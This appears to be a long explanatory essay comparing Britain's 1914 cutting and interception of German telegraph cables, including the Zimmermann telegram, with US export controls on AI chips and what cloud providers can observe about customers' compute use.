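# Britain's 1914 cutting of German telegraph cables as a precedent for control of AI chips and cloud computing

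## Britain's telegraph network before 1914 and why it is compared with AI computing

A submarine telegraph cable was an insulated copper line on the seabed that carried coded electrical pulses between countries. The first international one joined England and France in 1850, and a permanent cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866. British firms built and owned most of the network that followed. When war began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's overseas cables, which pushed German messages onto routes that Britain could block or read. Some writers on AI policy now treat the episode as a precedent for a state that controls compute, meaning the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised AI chips in data centres. Few of them develop the comparison in detail. How well it holds depends first on what Britain controlled and how it came to use that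 control.

### The network and its owners

Telegraph cables had very little capacity. A typical transatlantic cable in the 1890s carried about 40 words a minute, according to *Digital Chokepoints*, by the economists Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache (2026), which uses a database of every known international submarine cable since 1850. Clerks decoded the messages by hand. Even so, the historian Bruton notes in *British cable telegraphy in World War One* that news that had once taken up to six months to reach distant parts of the world now arrived within hours. Signals weakened with distance, so companies kept relay stations along the long ocean routes, often on remote islands, where staff received each message and sent it onward. Anyone who controlled a relay station could also copy messages or hold them back.

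Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that by 1900 about 65% of the world's telegraph messages travelled over British-controlled cables. This first estimate covers a single year, and they intend to extend the historical series. An older measure, which counts cables instead of messages, gives a similar share. In *Undersea cables and the vulnerability of American power* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Aaron Bateman puts Britain's share of the world's cables in the 1890s at two thirds, with one private group, the Eastern and Associated Companies, owning about 45% of the total.

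Besides owning telegraph lines, British firms had most of the expertise in making cable and most of the specialised ships that laid and repaired it. They also held a monopoly on gutta-percha, the natural latex that insulated the copper under water. A cable company needed a government's permission to bring its line ashore, and a great many of the useful landing sites were in the British Empire. British landing licences let the government take possession of a company's cables in an emergency. Britain also had the world's strongest navy, which its cable ships needed to cut enemy lines in wartime and to repair their own side's lines safely.

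The best-known example of this position was the All Red Line, a British cable route around the world named after the colour of British territory on maps. The last gap was the Pacific. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and three Australian colonies shared the cost, about £2 million, of a cable from British Columbia to Australia and New Zealand by way of Fanning Island, Fiji and Norfolk Island. Britain had annexed Fanning Island in 1888 because the cable would need a mid-ocean relay station. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian engineer who had campaigned for the cable for years, told a Toronto audience in 1904 that its completion on 31 October 1902 had encircled the globe by telegraph for the first time. The speech survives as the Empire Club's *Our Empire Cables*.

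The All Red Line was meant to land only on British-controlled territory, though Bruton notes that its builders may occasionally have compromised. Official policy was less strict. In 1902 a government committee under Lord Balfour of Burleigh recommended that every important colony or naval base have one cable touching only British or friendly neutral soil, with several alternative routes wherever wartime communication was essential. Otherwise it favoured free trade in cables and opposed general state purchase of them.

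The alternative routes mattered most. In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, calculated how many cables an enemy would have to cut to isolate parts of the empire. According to Bruton, the results were 49 for Britain, 15 for Canada and 5 for South Africa. These figures don't directly measure how easily Britain could cut off a rival, which depended on how few cables the rival had and where they ran.

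### From Fashoda to the war plans

In 1898, Britain used its control of telegraph routes against another great power, France, when a British force under General Kitchener confronted a small French expedition under Captain Marchand at Fashoda on the Upper Nile. The British had a telegraph line from Omdurman through Cairo to London and refused to let the French use it, leaving them to rely on couriers. For a time during the diplomatic crisis, Britain therefore largely controlled what the French government knew. Kitchener sent home selectively bad news about the French party's condition, and Paris came to believe that Marchand was in serious trouble, which contributed to the French decision to back down. The case is small, and much of the line ran overland. Porcellacchia and colleagues take this account from Headrick (1992), *The Invisible Weapon*, a political history of telecommunications from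 1851 to 1945.

Britain interfered with telegraph traffic on a much larger scale during the Boer War of 1899–1902. From October 1899 British authorities censored, rerouted or blocked telegrams to and from southern Africa, partly to suppress independent war reporting and partly to disrupt contact between the Boer republics and their sympathisers in Europe. They banned all telegrams in cipher or a foreign language south of Aden, the British port near the mouth of the Red Sea, unless the messages went through London for approval. France and Germany were neutral, but the restrictions also curtailed their communications with their own African colonies. Both protested and went on to build more cables of their own.

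Britain had a legal basis for at least some of this. The telegraph convention signed at St Petersburg in 1875 allowed a government to stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the security of the state. A government could also suspend service on particular lines for as long as it liked, if it told the other signatories at once. Some officials in London doubted that using such powers freely was wise. In a confidential paper written soon after the Hague peace conference of 1899, they suggested that a country with Britain's commerce and navy might be best served by keeping cables on neutral territory free. Britain owned most of the network, so it had the most to lose if cutting and censoring cables became normal.

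In 1904 the British government produced a memorandum on protecting British cables and destroying the enemy's, and in August of that year it sent the colonies another on wartime censorship. The plans were detailed. For Hong Kong, the Colonial Defence Committee proposed a staff of one censor, five assistants and, whenever the rules permitted coded messages, fourteen decoding clerks, all of them British subjects by birth. A set of instructions was ready to issue, and the committee wanted the details revised at least once a year.

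The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Submarine cable communications in time of war*, a 20-page report that its standing sub-committee signed on 11 December 1911, contained the estimate of 49 cuts and set out Britain's options for controlling communications, intercepting enemy messages and isolating rival powers. The sub-committee wanted wireless telegraphy, which was still new, kept only as a reserve to the cables because an enemy could jam or overhear it. The naval historian Boyd records in *The security of subsea cables* that a year later the committee approved a plan for the Post Office, under Admiralty direction, to cut all of Germany's main international cables if necessary. The cutting of August 1914 therefore carried out a policy that officials had already debated, staffed and approved.

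### Headrick and his critics

Headrick's book remains the usual starting point for this history. Headrick argues that telecommunication gave people more choices but did not determine which ones they made. Cables and radio served peace in quiet periods, as their early promoters had predicted, but became tools of rival interests as tension grew, and finally weapons. In Headrick's view, other powers realized in 1898 and 1899 how far their communications "depended on the goodwill of Great Britain". A reviewer for *Journalism History* valued the book chiefly for its many examples and its detail.

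Winseck and Pike (2007) raise a more serious objection in *Communication and Empire*, where they argue that historians have exaggerated the role of imperial rivalry in building the network. Much of it was in place before imperialism peaked, and they give more weight to economic booms and busts, early international law and corporate cartels. Their article from the same research, *Communication and empire* (2008), names Headrick among the writers who treat the whole period as a struggle between nations for control of communication. In their view, such accounts rely on older works that project the conflict of the First World War onto the decades before it. They describe multinational companies that divided markets among themselves and did not simply follow any government's orders.

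The disagreement is limited, because Winseck and Pike accept that states intervened much more forcefully from about 1895. They quote an American lecturer who told naval officers in 1901 that governments had only begun laying cables for strategic rather than commercial reasons in the previous ten years. Their evidence weakens the case that Britain built the network as a weapon, but it does not cast doubt on the censorship of 1899 or the plans of 1904 to 1912. If anything, it makes the telegraph look more like the AI industry, although neither scholar draws that parallel. In both cases, private firms seeking profit built infrastructure that the world came to rely on, and their home government realised afterwards how it could use that infrastructure.

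### Chokepoints and compute

Political scientists and economists call positions like Britain's chokepoints, meaning points in a network that a target depends on, that someone else controls, and that are hard to replace. All three conditions must hold. A country that makes little use of a network loses little if it is excluded, and a country with a good alternative can move its traffic. Porcellacchia and colleagues apply the term to submarine cables then and now, and they estimate that roughly 70% of international data flows today cross at least one cable wholly or partly owned by American firms. That figure is the nearest modern counterpart to the British 65%, but it does not measure who controls chips.

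Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, the political scientists who did most to bring the idea into current debate, distinguish two things that a state can do from such a position. It can watch what passes through the network (the "panopticon effect", here called interception) or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect", here called denial). Their book *Underground Empire* (2023) gives recent American examples, and Pelc's review of it, *Weaponized Plumbing* (2023), covers the main ones. After the September 2001 attacks, American telephone companies gave the National Security Agency access to their international cable traffic. The US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT, the messaging system through which the world's banks arrange payments. Later, under American pressure, SWIFT cut off Iran's banks, and Iranian exports fell by 75%.

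Pelc agrees with most of this but doubts that network power is easy to separate from ordinary power. European banks had put SWIFT in Belgium to keep it out of American control, and the United States got its data by making an agreement with European governments. The same caution applies to the telegraph, since Britain's cables would have been much less useful in wartime without the Royal Navy.

AI computing also depends on a small number of companies and countries. An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, as training and running a large model requires. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres. Those who do not own a data centre can buy cloud access, which means renting computing power in someone else's over a network. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures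 the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. The largest cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Pelc adds that a disproportionate share of the world's data centres is in the United States, with the best-known cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, and calls TSMC a potential single point of failure for the whole AI boom. The United States therefore holds a strong position, but its control over chips depends on the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, whereas most of the cable factories, cable ships and relay islands that Britain relied on were British.

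Telegraph cables, like frontier AI, required a great deal of capital. Once one network reached nearly everywhere, other countries had good reason to send their messages through it instead of building another. Frontier AI companies must spend very large sums on chips, data centres and skilled people before they earn anything, and the first few to reach that scale attract most of the customers. The telegraph network also needed landing rights, relay stations and repair ships, which were scarce, much as AI depends on a few chip factories and their equipment. A country with neither the chips nor the models would have to rely on foreign suppliers, who could slow its access, attach conditions to it or withdraw it.

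Proponents also argue that Britain governed the network more through routing, prices and censorship than through treaties, which made its coercion flexible and easy to deny. Britain did have this flexibility, and a cloud company has something similar when it can rewrite its terms of service. There is less evidence that the coercion was easy to deny. Britain censored telegrams openly enough during the Boer War that other governments formally protested, and the St Petersburg convention required states to give notice when they suspended service.

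According to the same account, Britain's power was limited because rivals could replace the network it controlled with their own or a third party's. Radio reduced the need for cables, other powers laid new lines, and governments grew wary of relying on a foreign hub. British leverage lasted as long as the alternatives were expensive or inferior.

The 1914 precedent involves three mechanisms, which may carry over to compute to different degrees. Denial stops a rival from using the network or the input. Interception lets the controlling state learn from whatever the rival still sends through the network. Substitution, the rival's switch to alternatives, weakens both, and its speed determines how long they remain effective.

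## How Britain cut Germany's cables, and how the United States restricts AI chips

### Cutting the cables

Britain declared war on Germany at 11 p.m. on 4 August 1914. A few hours later the *Alert*, an old paddle steamer that the Post Office used for cable repairs, left Dover to look for German lines on the bed of the English Channel. Superintendent Bourdeaux, who directed the work, was the only person aboard who knew its purpose. The Royal Navy had no warship to spare as an escort. Germany had five cables in the Channel, which ran to Brest in France, Vigo in Spain, Tenerife and the Azores, and through the Azores to New York.

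Cutting a cable took much the same skills as repairing one. The crew dragged a grapnel, a pronged iron hook, across the seabed until it caught the line, then winched the line up to the bow and cut it. They began with the cable to Spain and cut four during the night. The weather worsened, and they lost many of their grapnels on the fifth cable. They cut it just as a flotilla of unidentified destroyers approached. The destroyers turned out to be French, and their crews cheered when they learned what the *Alert* was doing.

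Archival records indicate that the *Alert* cut the cables, but many later accounts name the wrong ship. Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Zimmermann Telegram* credits the *Telconia*, a privately owned cable steamer, based on an interview with a retired naval officer decades afterwards. Ashdown's *CS Alert* (2021) and the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications correctly identify the *Alert*. The *Telconia* seems to have joined in only later in the war.

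Fairclough (2020), in *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare*, counts six more cuts in the following weeks, all to cables between Germany and Britain. Britain and its allies then targeted the stations that connected Germany's overseas network. The island of Yap in the western Pacific had a radio station and cables to Shanghai, the Dutch East Indies and Guam, from which messages could pass to the United States. A British cruiser shelled the radio station in August, and Japan occupied the island in October. In Africa, most of the German stations were high-powered radio transmitters. Losing one of them also kept Germany from using its cable from Liberia to South America. By May 1915, when South African troops took Windhoek and its transmitter, Germany could no longer reach the rest of the world through Africa.

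That left German equipment in neutral countries, where Britain tried diplomacy first. The United States and Liberia acted to stop Germany from using its facilities on their soil. Spain, Portugal and Brazil did not, and between November 1914 and September 1915 Britain had German cables cut inside their territory too.

Germany retaliated, though with fewer means. It cut the Baltic cables that connected Britain and France with Russia. In September 1914 a landing party from the cruiser *Nürnberg* disabled the relay station at Fanning Island, which interrupted the Pacific section of the All Red Line. In November the Germans raided the station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. The station's staff had built a fake cable after London refused their request for military protection. The raiders cut the fake cable, and the station could keep working, according to the Museum of the History of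 Science, Oxford.

Towards the end of the war Germany also used submarines to cut cables. The Naval Submarine League describes a U-boat moving slowly on battery power 10 to 20 feet above the seabed, towing a grapnel with a cutting mechanism on a wire rope. An engineer inside watched a gauge showing the rope's tension, which rose suddenly when the grapnel caught something. The submarines also threatened repair ships. Porcellacchia and colleagues say the method became increasingly effective, and commercial, diplomatic and military messages competed for less and less capacity across the Atlantic.

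### Which cables the two navies chose

The same economists have compiled a database of deliberate attacks on cables. They found more than 250 incidents since 1850 and kept the 147 that they could verify in three well-documented wars, including 67 by both sides in the First World War. The total is provisional, since they count at least 91 incidents up to 1945 elsewhere in their paper.

They then tested whether navies targeted the cables that mattered most. For each of 412 German-controlled and 471 British-controlled cables in European seas and the North Atlantic, they used a routing model to estimate the share of the owner's telegraph traffic that the cable carried, then compared that share with whether the enemy cut the cable in a given year of either world war. When traffic was one standard deviation higher, the yearly chance of a cut was 1.2 percentage points higher for a German cable and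 0.3 points higher for a British one. Cuts were rare, so the chance more than doubled in both cases.

The traffic figures come from a model because no complete record of messages survives, and traffic alone explains under 2% of the variation in which German cables the British cut. The German estimate falls by more than half once the regression accounts for cable length, direct links to the enemy, and differences between years and wars, but it remains statistically significant. The navies therefore did tend to pick important cables, but other factors also mattered a good deal, presumably including which cables a ship could reach.

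### How isolated Germany was

Germany lost its direct cables to the Americas, but it could still send messages abroad. It had land lines to its neighbours, a powerful radio transmitter at Nauen near Berlin, couriers who slipped through the blockade, and help from neutral governments such as Sweden's, which sent German messages among their own. Some of these routes crossed British-controlled territory, which is how Britain read the Zimmermann telegram of 1917.

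Fairclough argues that losing secure communication with overseas stations kept Germany from fighting a worldwide war. This is surely partly true, but the Allies were also capturing Germany's colonies and hunting its ships in the same months, and either would have had a similar effect. German cruisers also raided Fanning Island and the Cocos Islands after the August cuts, so they could still do damage far from home.

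Germany struggled to transfer money and buy supplies outside Europe. The cable cuts reinforced a naval blockade that was already stopping goods. Even if a German buyer could have wired an order to New York, the cargo would still have had to get past the Royal Navy. Nobody has measured how much of the economic damage came from the cable cuts.

Britain could get its version of events to American newspapers quickly, while Germany had trouble answering. This advantage took a long time to have an effect, as the United States stayed neutral until April 1917, and Fairclough gives the sinking of American merchant ships as the main reason it joined the war. The Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria both joined Germany after the cuts, and Berlin could reach both without an ocean cable, so Fairclough goes too far in also crediting the information blockade with preventing Germany from winning other states to its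 side.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States denies China access to advanced chips mainly through export controls, laws that ban sales of listed goods or services to foreign buyers or require a licence for them. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse. The same rules restricted chip-making equipment and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories.

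The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon had a version for China, the A800, which had the same score but was legal to sell because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

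In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the connection limit and adding a measure of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, which helps it run finished models. Each version of the rule set precise limits, and each time Nvidia built a chip that stayed just within them. In December 2024 the department also restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

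Policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and capped chip sales to most of them. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, and in May it dropped the Biden rule, days before companies had to comply. By July it had reversed the H20 decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government took a 25% cut, and a January 2026 rule allowed licences case by case. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

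Permission to sell has not led to steady sales. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang has acknowledged that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

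*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much compute each country has, based on 500 large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and companies have installed many more chips since, so these figures are only a rough guide to each country's share in December 2026. They also count compute by where it is located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share.

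### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 Congress is close to writing tighter limits into law. Members moved in July to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time. Politico considered this a significant endorsement (cited in Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), and Faisal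 describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and would cover Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own rules.

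None of this was law as of 4 December. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and the president had to sign it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

### Cable cutting and chip controls compared

In choosing their targets, both Britain and the United States aimed to do the most harm to a rival with the fewest cuts or bans. The British tended to cut the cables that carried the most German traffic. American officials set their limits around the chips most useful for training large models and mostly leave ordinary processors alone. Neither Fairclough's history nor the reporting on the bills makes this comparison between cables and chips.

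Cutting telegraph cables works much faster than restricting chips. A cable stops carrying messages when someone cuts it, but a data centre full of H20s goes on working after Washington bans the next shipment. Its owner falls behind only gradually, as chips wear out and competitors buy better ones. Chinese companies also have time to stock up, because Congress has debated the present bills in public for months, whereas Britain kept its plan so quiet that the *Alert*'s own crew didn't know it. Controls on servicing should act faster than chip bans, because chip-making machines need regular maintenance. However, negotiators have softened that part of the MATCH Act. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would let it do so with American permission.

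The legal position is also different. The Paris convention of 1884 made it an offence to damage a submarine cable deliberately or through culpable negligence, but Article 15 left belligerents free to act. The Hague rules of 1907 protected only cables between occupied and neutral territory, and allowed exceptions for "absolute necessity". Britain could therefore cut German cables on the high seas without breaking either treaty. The United States had done much the same in 1898, when it cut or censored every cable link between Spain and Cuba. Britain's cuts inside Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian territory were harder to defend, because the law of neutrality barred warring states from hostile acts there.

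A government can impose export controls in peacetime on a country with which it trades and negotiates, and it can later withdraw them, as the United States did with its April 2025 restriction on the H20 chip. Companies can lobby against the controls, and the target can complain, as China did at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. China has also responded with its own controls, on gallium and germanium in 2023 and on several rare earths in 2025. Ashdown compares the *Alert*'s mission with offensive cyber operations, which are a closer match in this respect because they too are hostile acts against someone else's system.

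Britain also needed less help, and the owners of the German cables had no say. American chip controls depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, and also on Japan, which supplies other essential equipment. Washington had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own equipment controls, which took effect in 2023. It can press reluctant partners, because American law can require a licence for goods made abroad if they rely on American technology. This makes the two cases more alike, since Britain also asked third countries for help and overrode the ones that refused. But Britain could finish the job by cutting the cables, whereas the United States has to keep Dutch and Japanese firms complying for years. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Netherlands could lose a lot of business.

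Britain destroyed German property, while the United States withholds goods that its own companies and its allies' companies would like to sell. Export controls leave China's existing data centres intact, and the sellers bear part of the cost. The controls therefore resemble those the West used in the Cold War more than the cable cutting of August 1914. Through a committee called CoCom, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced telecommunications technology to the Soviet bloc. Porcellacchia and colleagues note that the West also kept the bloc off its growing cable network without declaring a formal telecommunications embargo, and the Soviet Union had to rely on its own land cables, radio and satellites.

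## How Britain read German messages, and what cloud providers can see

Cutting Germany's telegraph lines in 1914 helped Britain intercept German messages, because Britain left its own lines working. A state that blocks all of a rival's messages, by contrast, has nothing left to read. In a hypothetical case, a country sends 100 messages abroad each day, 70 over lines that a rival controls and 30 over its own. If the rival cuts the country's own lines and the country sends all 100 over the rival's, the share open to interception rises from 70% to 100%.

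The real gain could be larger, because a careful government sends its most secret messages on its own lines, and the cut diverts those messages. It could also be smaller, because the country may drop some messages or send them by courier, and the rival can read only those whose codes it has broken. If the rival can decode one message in ten, the cut raises the number it reads each day from 7 to 10. If its codebreakers then learn to read half, the number rises to 50.

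### The route of the Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. The German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, knew this might bring the United States into the war. On 16 January he sent a coded telegram for the German envoy in Mexico City. If the United States joined the war, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, money, and German support for reconquering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

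*British Signals Intelligence and the 1916 Easter Rising in Ireland*, by the historian Daniel Larsen, describes three ways Germany could reach its embassy in Washington. Sweden sent German telegrams among its own through Buenos Aires, but this "Swedish Roundabout" was slow. Messages could also go through a German-owned radio station at Sayville on Long Island, but the US Navy had taken it over and banned coded messages. The fastest route was the American government's diplomatic telegraph service. The German ambassador, Count Bernstorff, had argued that if Washington wanted to negotiate through him, it had to let him communicate with Berlin, and the Americans sometimes agreed.

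Accounts differ on whether the terms allowed coded messages. The US Naval History and Heritage Command says that German messages were supposed to be uncoded and that the Germans persuaded the American ambassador in Berlin to make an exception, while Larsen describes an arrangement for coded messages. The ambassador certainly asked about this telegram. According to a German inquiry of April 1917, translated in *The Zimmermann Telegram* in the US National Security Agency's journal, officials told him it concerned the Allies' reply to President Wilson, who was trying to arrange peace.

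The ambassador received the text at 3 p.m. and forwarded it through the American embassy in Copenhagen. From there it travelled by cable from Søndervig in Denmark to Newcastle, went on to London, and crossed the Atlantic on British cables, according to the European history encyclopedia EHNE. American telegrams from Berlin had to take this route because the warring sides had cut the telegraph links between them. The only route that avoided Britain was a French cable from Denmark to Calais, which was often out of order. The State Department delivered the telegram to Bernstorff on 19 January. Bernstorff's staff decoded it, put it into an older code that the envoy in Mexico had, and sent it on through the American company Western Union.

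### How Britain read it and hid the source

Britain had two codebreaking groups. Room 40, the Admiralty's section, worked on German naval and diplomatic codes. MI1(b), the War Office's section, worked mainly on the codes of neutral countries. Larsen (2016), in *British Codebreaking and American Diplomatic Telegrams, 1914-1915*, estimates that MI1(b) finished solving the American codes between October 1915 and January 1916. These codes were weak because they listed words and phrases in alphabetical order, each with a code number or code word, so a codebreaker who had worked out one entry could narrow down those around it. German telegrams in the American traffic were also easy to spot because they began with an American header asking the recipient to pass them on.

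The German text was in code 0075, which Germany had used only since July 1916. Room 40 could read enough of it to understand the proposal, but not all of it. Britain also couldn't show the message to Washington without revealing that it read American telegrams, and if Germany found out that Britain could read its messages, it would change its codes.

Captain Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, solved both problems by getting a second copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City through a contact. The Naval History and Heritage Command says the British bribed this contact. The second copy was in the older code, 13040, which Room 40 had already mostly worked out, so it filled the gaps. Its different date and heading also made the leak appear to have happened in Mexico. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), by Foreign Office historians, gives a similar account of the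 deception.

Britain held the telegram back for more than two weeks, hoping that German submarine warfare would be enough to bring the Americans into the war. When it was not, British officials gave the telegram to the American ambassador in London on 22 February. The Americans then found Bernstorff's coded message in Western Union's Washington files, and an American official in London decoded it with keys from Room 40, so President Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained and decoded it.

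The deception worked, and German investigators blamed a traitor. They noticed that the published text bore the date the telegram left Washington, 19 January, instead of the Berlin date, and took this as evidence that the newer code had not leaked. They also thought it improbable that anyone could have broken the older code so completely, since even "Arizona", which took four code groups, appeared in full.

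American newspapers published the telegram on 1 March. Some readers thought it was an Allied forgery until Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine. The public was outraged, and Congress declared war on 6 April. The telegram's importance is easy to overstate, because Washington had already broken off relations with Germany on 3 February over the submarine campaign. *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), the Western Front Association's review of Thomas Boghardt's history of the affair, says that the telegram triggered American entry into the war but was not the cause. The National Security Agency's account likewise concludes that it hastened American entry, which was probably coming anyway.

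### How much the cable cutting explains

If Germany had had a working cable of its own, it would not have needed to ask the Americans for help, so the cuts of August 1914 were an important cause of the interception. Germany still had a slower way to send secret messages across the Atlantic without using British cables. Zimmermann could have sent the instructions to Washington by cargo submarine, but Fairclough says there was no time before the campaign began on 1 February.

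The British did not necessarily read the messages that passed through London. The best evidence comes from the Easter Rising, the Irish rebellion of 24 April 1916. Berlin and its Washington embassy exchanged telegrams about landing arms in Ireland, and in 1921 the British government published eleven of them. Larsen compared the routes and decryption dates and concluded that Room 40 can reliably be shown to have had only one of the eleven before the rising, a four-sentence telegram that gave no sign that Germany had agreed to help. Room 40 seems to have decrypted another in October 1916 and one more in February 1917. Historians had long assumed that Room 40 read all eleven before the rising and that somebody suppressed the warning.

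Most of those telegrams had probably gone by the Swedish Roundabout, which almost certainly ran through Britain. In May 1916 Hall wrote to a colleague that he still couldn't work out how Bernstorff's messages reached Berlin. The earliest surviving decrypt from the route dates from 28 July. Ferris (2016) writes in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* that Room 40's diplomatic section didn't realise until July 1916 that British censors were keeping copies of foreign governments' coded cables. Britain therefore had physical access to messages for more than a year without reading them.

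British officials had partly caused this problem. Early in the war, the Swedish legation in Washington sent German messages directly to Stockholm. When the Foreign Office found out in early 1915, it protested and Sweden stopped. Germany then moved to the longer route through Buenos Aires, which Room 40 did not find until the following summer.

Captured codebooks contributed less to Britain's reading of the Zimmermann telegram than popular accounts suggest. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives much of the credit to the books that Russia recovered from the German cruiser *Magdeburg* in August 1914 and shared with Britain. Those books contained naval codes, and they cannot have included a diplomatic code that Germany introduced in 1916. They were much more useful in the North Sea, where Room 40 used them to warn the fleet that German ships were coming out. Cable cutting contributed little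 to that success, since warships at sea had to use radio anyway. Later research has discredited the story that Britain found code 13040 in a German agent's luggage in Persia.

Codebreaking skill was essential, but other countries had more of it than Britain when the war began. EHNE ranks Russia, France and Austria-Hungary as the most capable in 1914, and France had already broken German and British diplomatic codes using telegrams that passed through its own territory. EHNE attributes Britain's later lead largely to its place at the centre of the cable network. This supports the idea that controlling the network helped, but Britain owned most of the network before it cut any cables. The cuts added German messages to the traffic Britain already handled.

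American help probably mattered least. If Washington had refused to carry the telegram, Germany would most likely have sent it by the Swedish Roundabout, and by January 1917 Room 40 was reading messages on that route too.

### Whether Britain planned it

Historians disagree about why Britain cut the cables. The Naval History and Heritage Command says the aim was to force German messages onto radio and other routes that Britain could intercept. Nicholas Hiley's 1987 article on the origins of Room 40 gives the aim as isolating Germany, according to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*. Fairclough says the planners of 1911 wanted to disrupt Germany's military command, diplomacy and access to finance. The naval historian Dunley argues that the cuts pushed traffic onto Allied lines, but that Britain took some time to work out how to use this.

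Britain had little ability to break codes before the war. Room 40 took shape only in October 1914, two months after the first cuts. Its earliest recruits included naval college teachers who were free for the summer holidays and knew nothing about codes. It began work on diplomatic messages in 1915. If the British had cut the cables mainly to read secret German telegrams, they would surely have had people ready to decode them.

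Some in Britain had considered interception before the war. siginthistorian's *Preparing the Ground for Room 40* (2024), a blog post about the Admiralty's pre-war thinking, calls the contrary view untenable, and the Committee of Imperial Defence's 1911 report and the pre-war censorship plans support this. Most plausibly, Britain planned to isolate Germany and censor telegrams, but improvised the codebreaking that made the episode famous.

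The censors also handled far more messages than Room 40 did. Ferris estimates that between 1914 and 1919 they read 80 million cables and stopped 11 million of them, at least temporarily. Most were business telegrams in plain language or in commercial codes that Britain had copies of. The censors learned from them, for example, that American meatpackers were sending huge shipments to Denmark that were meant for Germany, and the navy could then seize the goods.

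The War Trade Intelligence Department organised this material in a card index of hundreds of thousands of names. Anyone who looked up a firm could find every intercepted message that mentioned it. The department opposed blocking suspicious firms, arguing that "more is to be gained by letting messages pass freely". It lost the argument, but the censors often compromised by letting a suspect's messages through and monitoring them. Cloud providers face the same dilemma, because cutting off a customer also ends the chance to observe it.

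### What a cloud provider can see

A telegraph clerk had to handle the text of a message to relay it, but a cloud provider can rent out chips without looking at what the customer does with them. It needs to know who is paying, how many chips they use, where and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and how much data moves between machines. Thousands of linked chips running at full power for weeks suggest that a customer is training a large AI model, whereas use that rises and falls with the working day suggests people using a finished one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use such signs to detect large training runs without examining customers' code or data.

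A customer can obscure these signs by splitting a job between several providers or renting through a shell company, and a provider that sees a large training run may not know whether the model is for medicine or weapons. Content is harder still to observe, because customers can encrypt stored data and keep the keys. A chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so whoever controls the machine might be able to read it then, but contracts restrict this, and newer Nvidia chips can shield data from the machine's operator during the calculation. Renting out chips therefore gives a provider information more like the card index of names and dealings than the text of the Zimmermann telegram.

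Providers see more when they also run the AI model, because users' questions reach their systems in readable form. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model in cyberattacks on about thirty organisations. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. This is the nearest modern equivalent to Room 40, though the reader was a private company and could see only what the group sent to Claude.

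### Cutting off cloud customers

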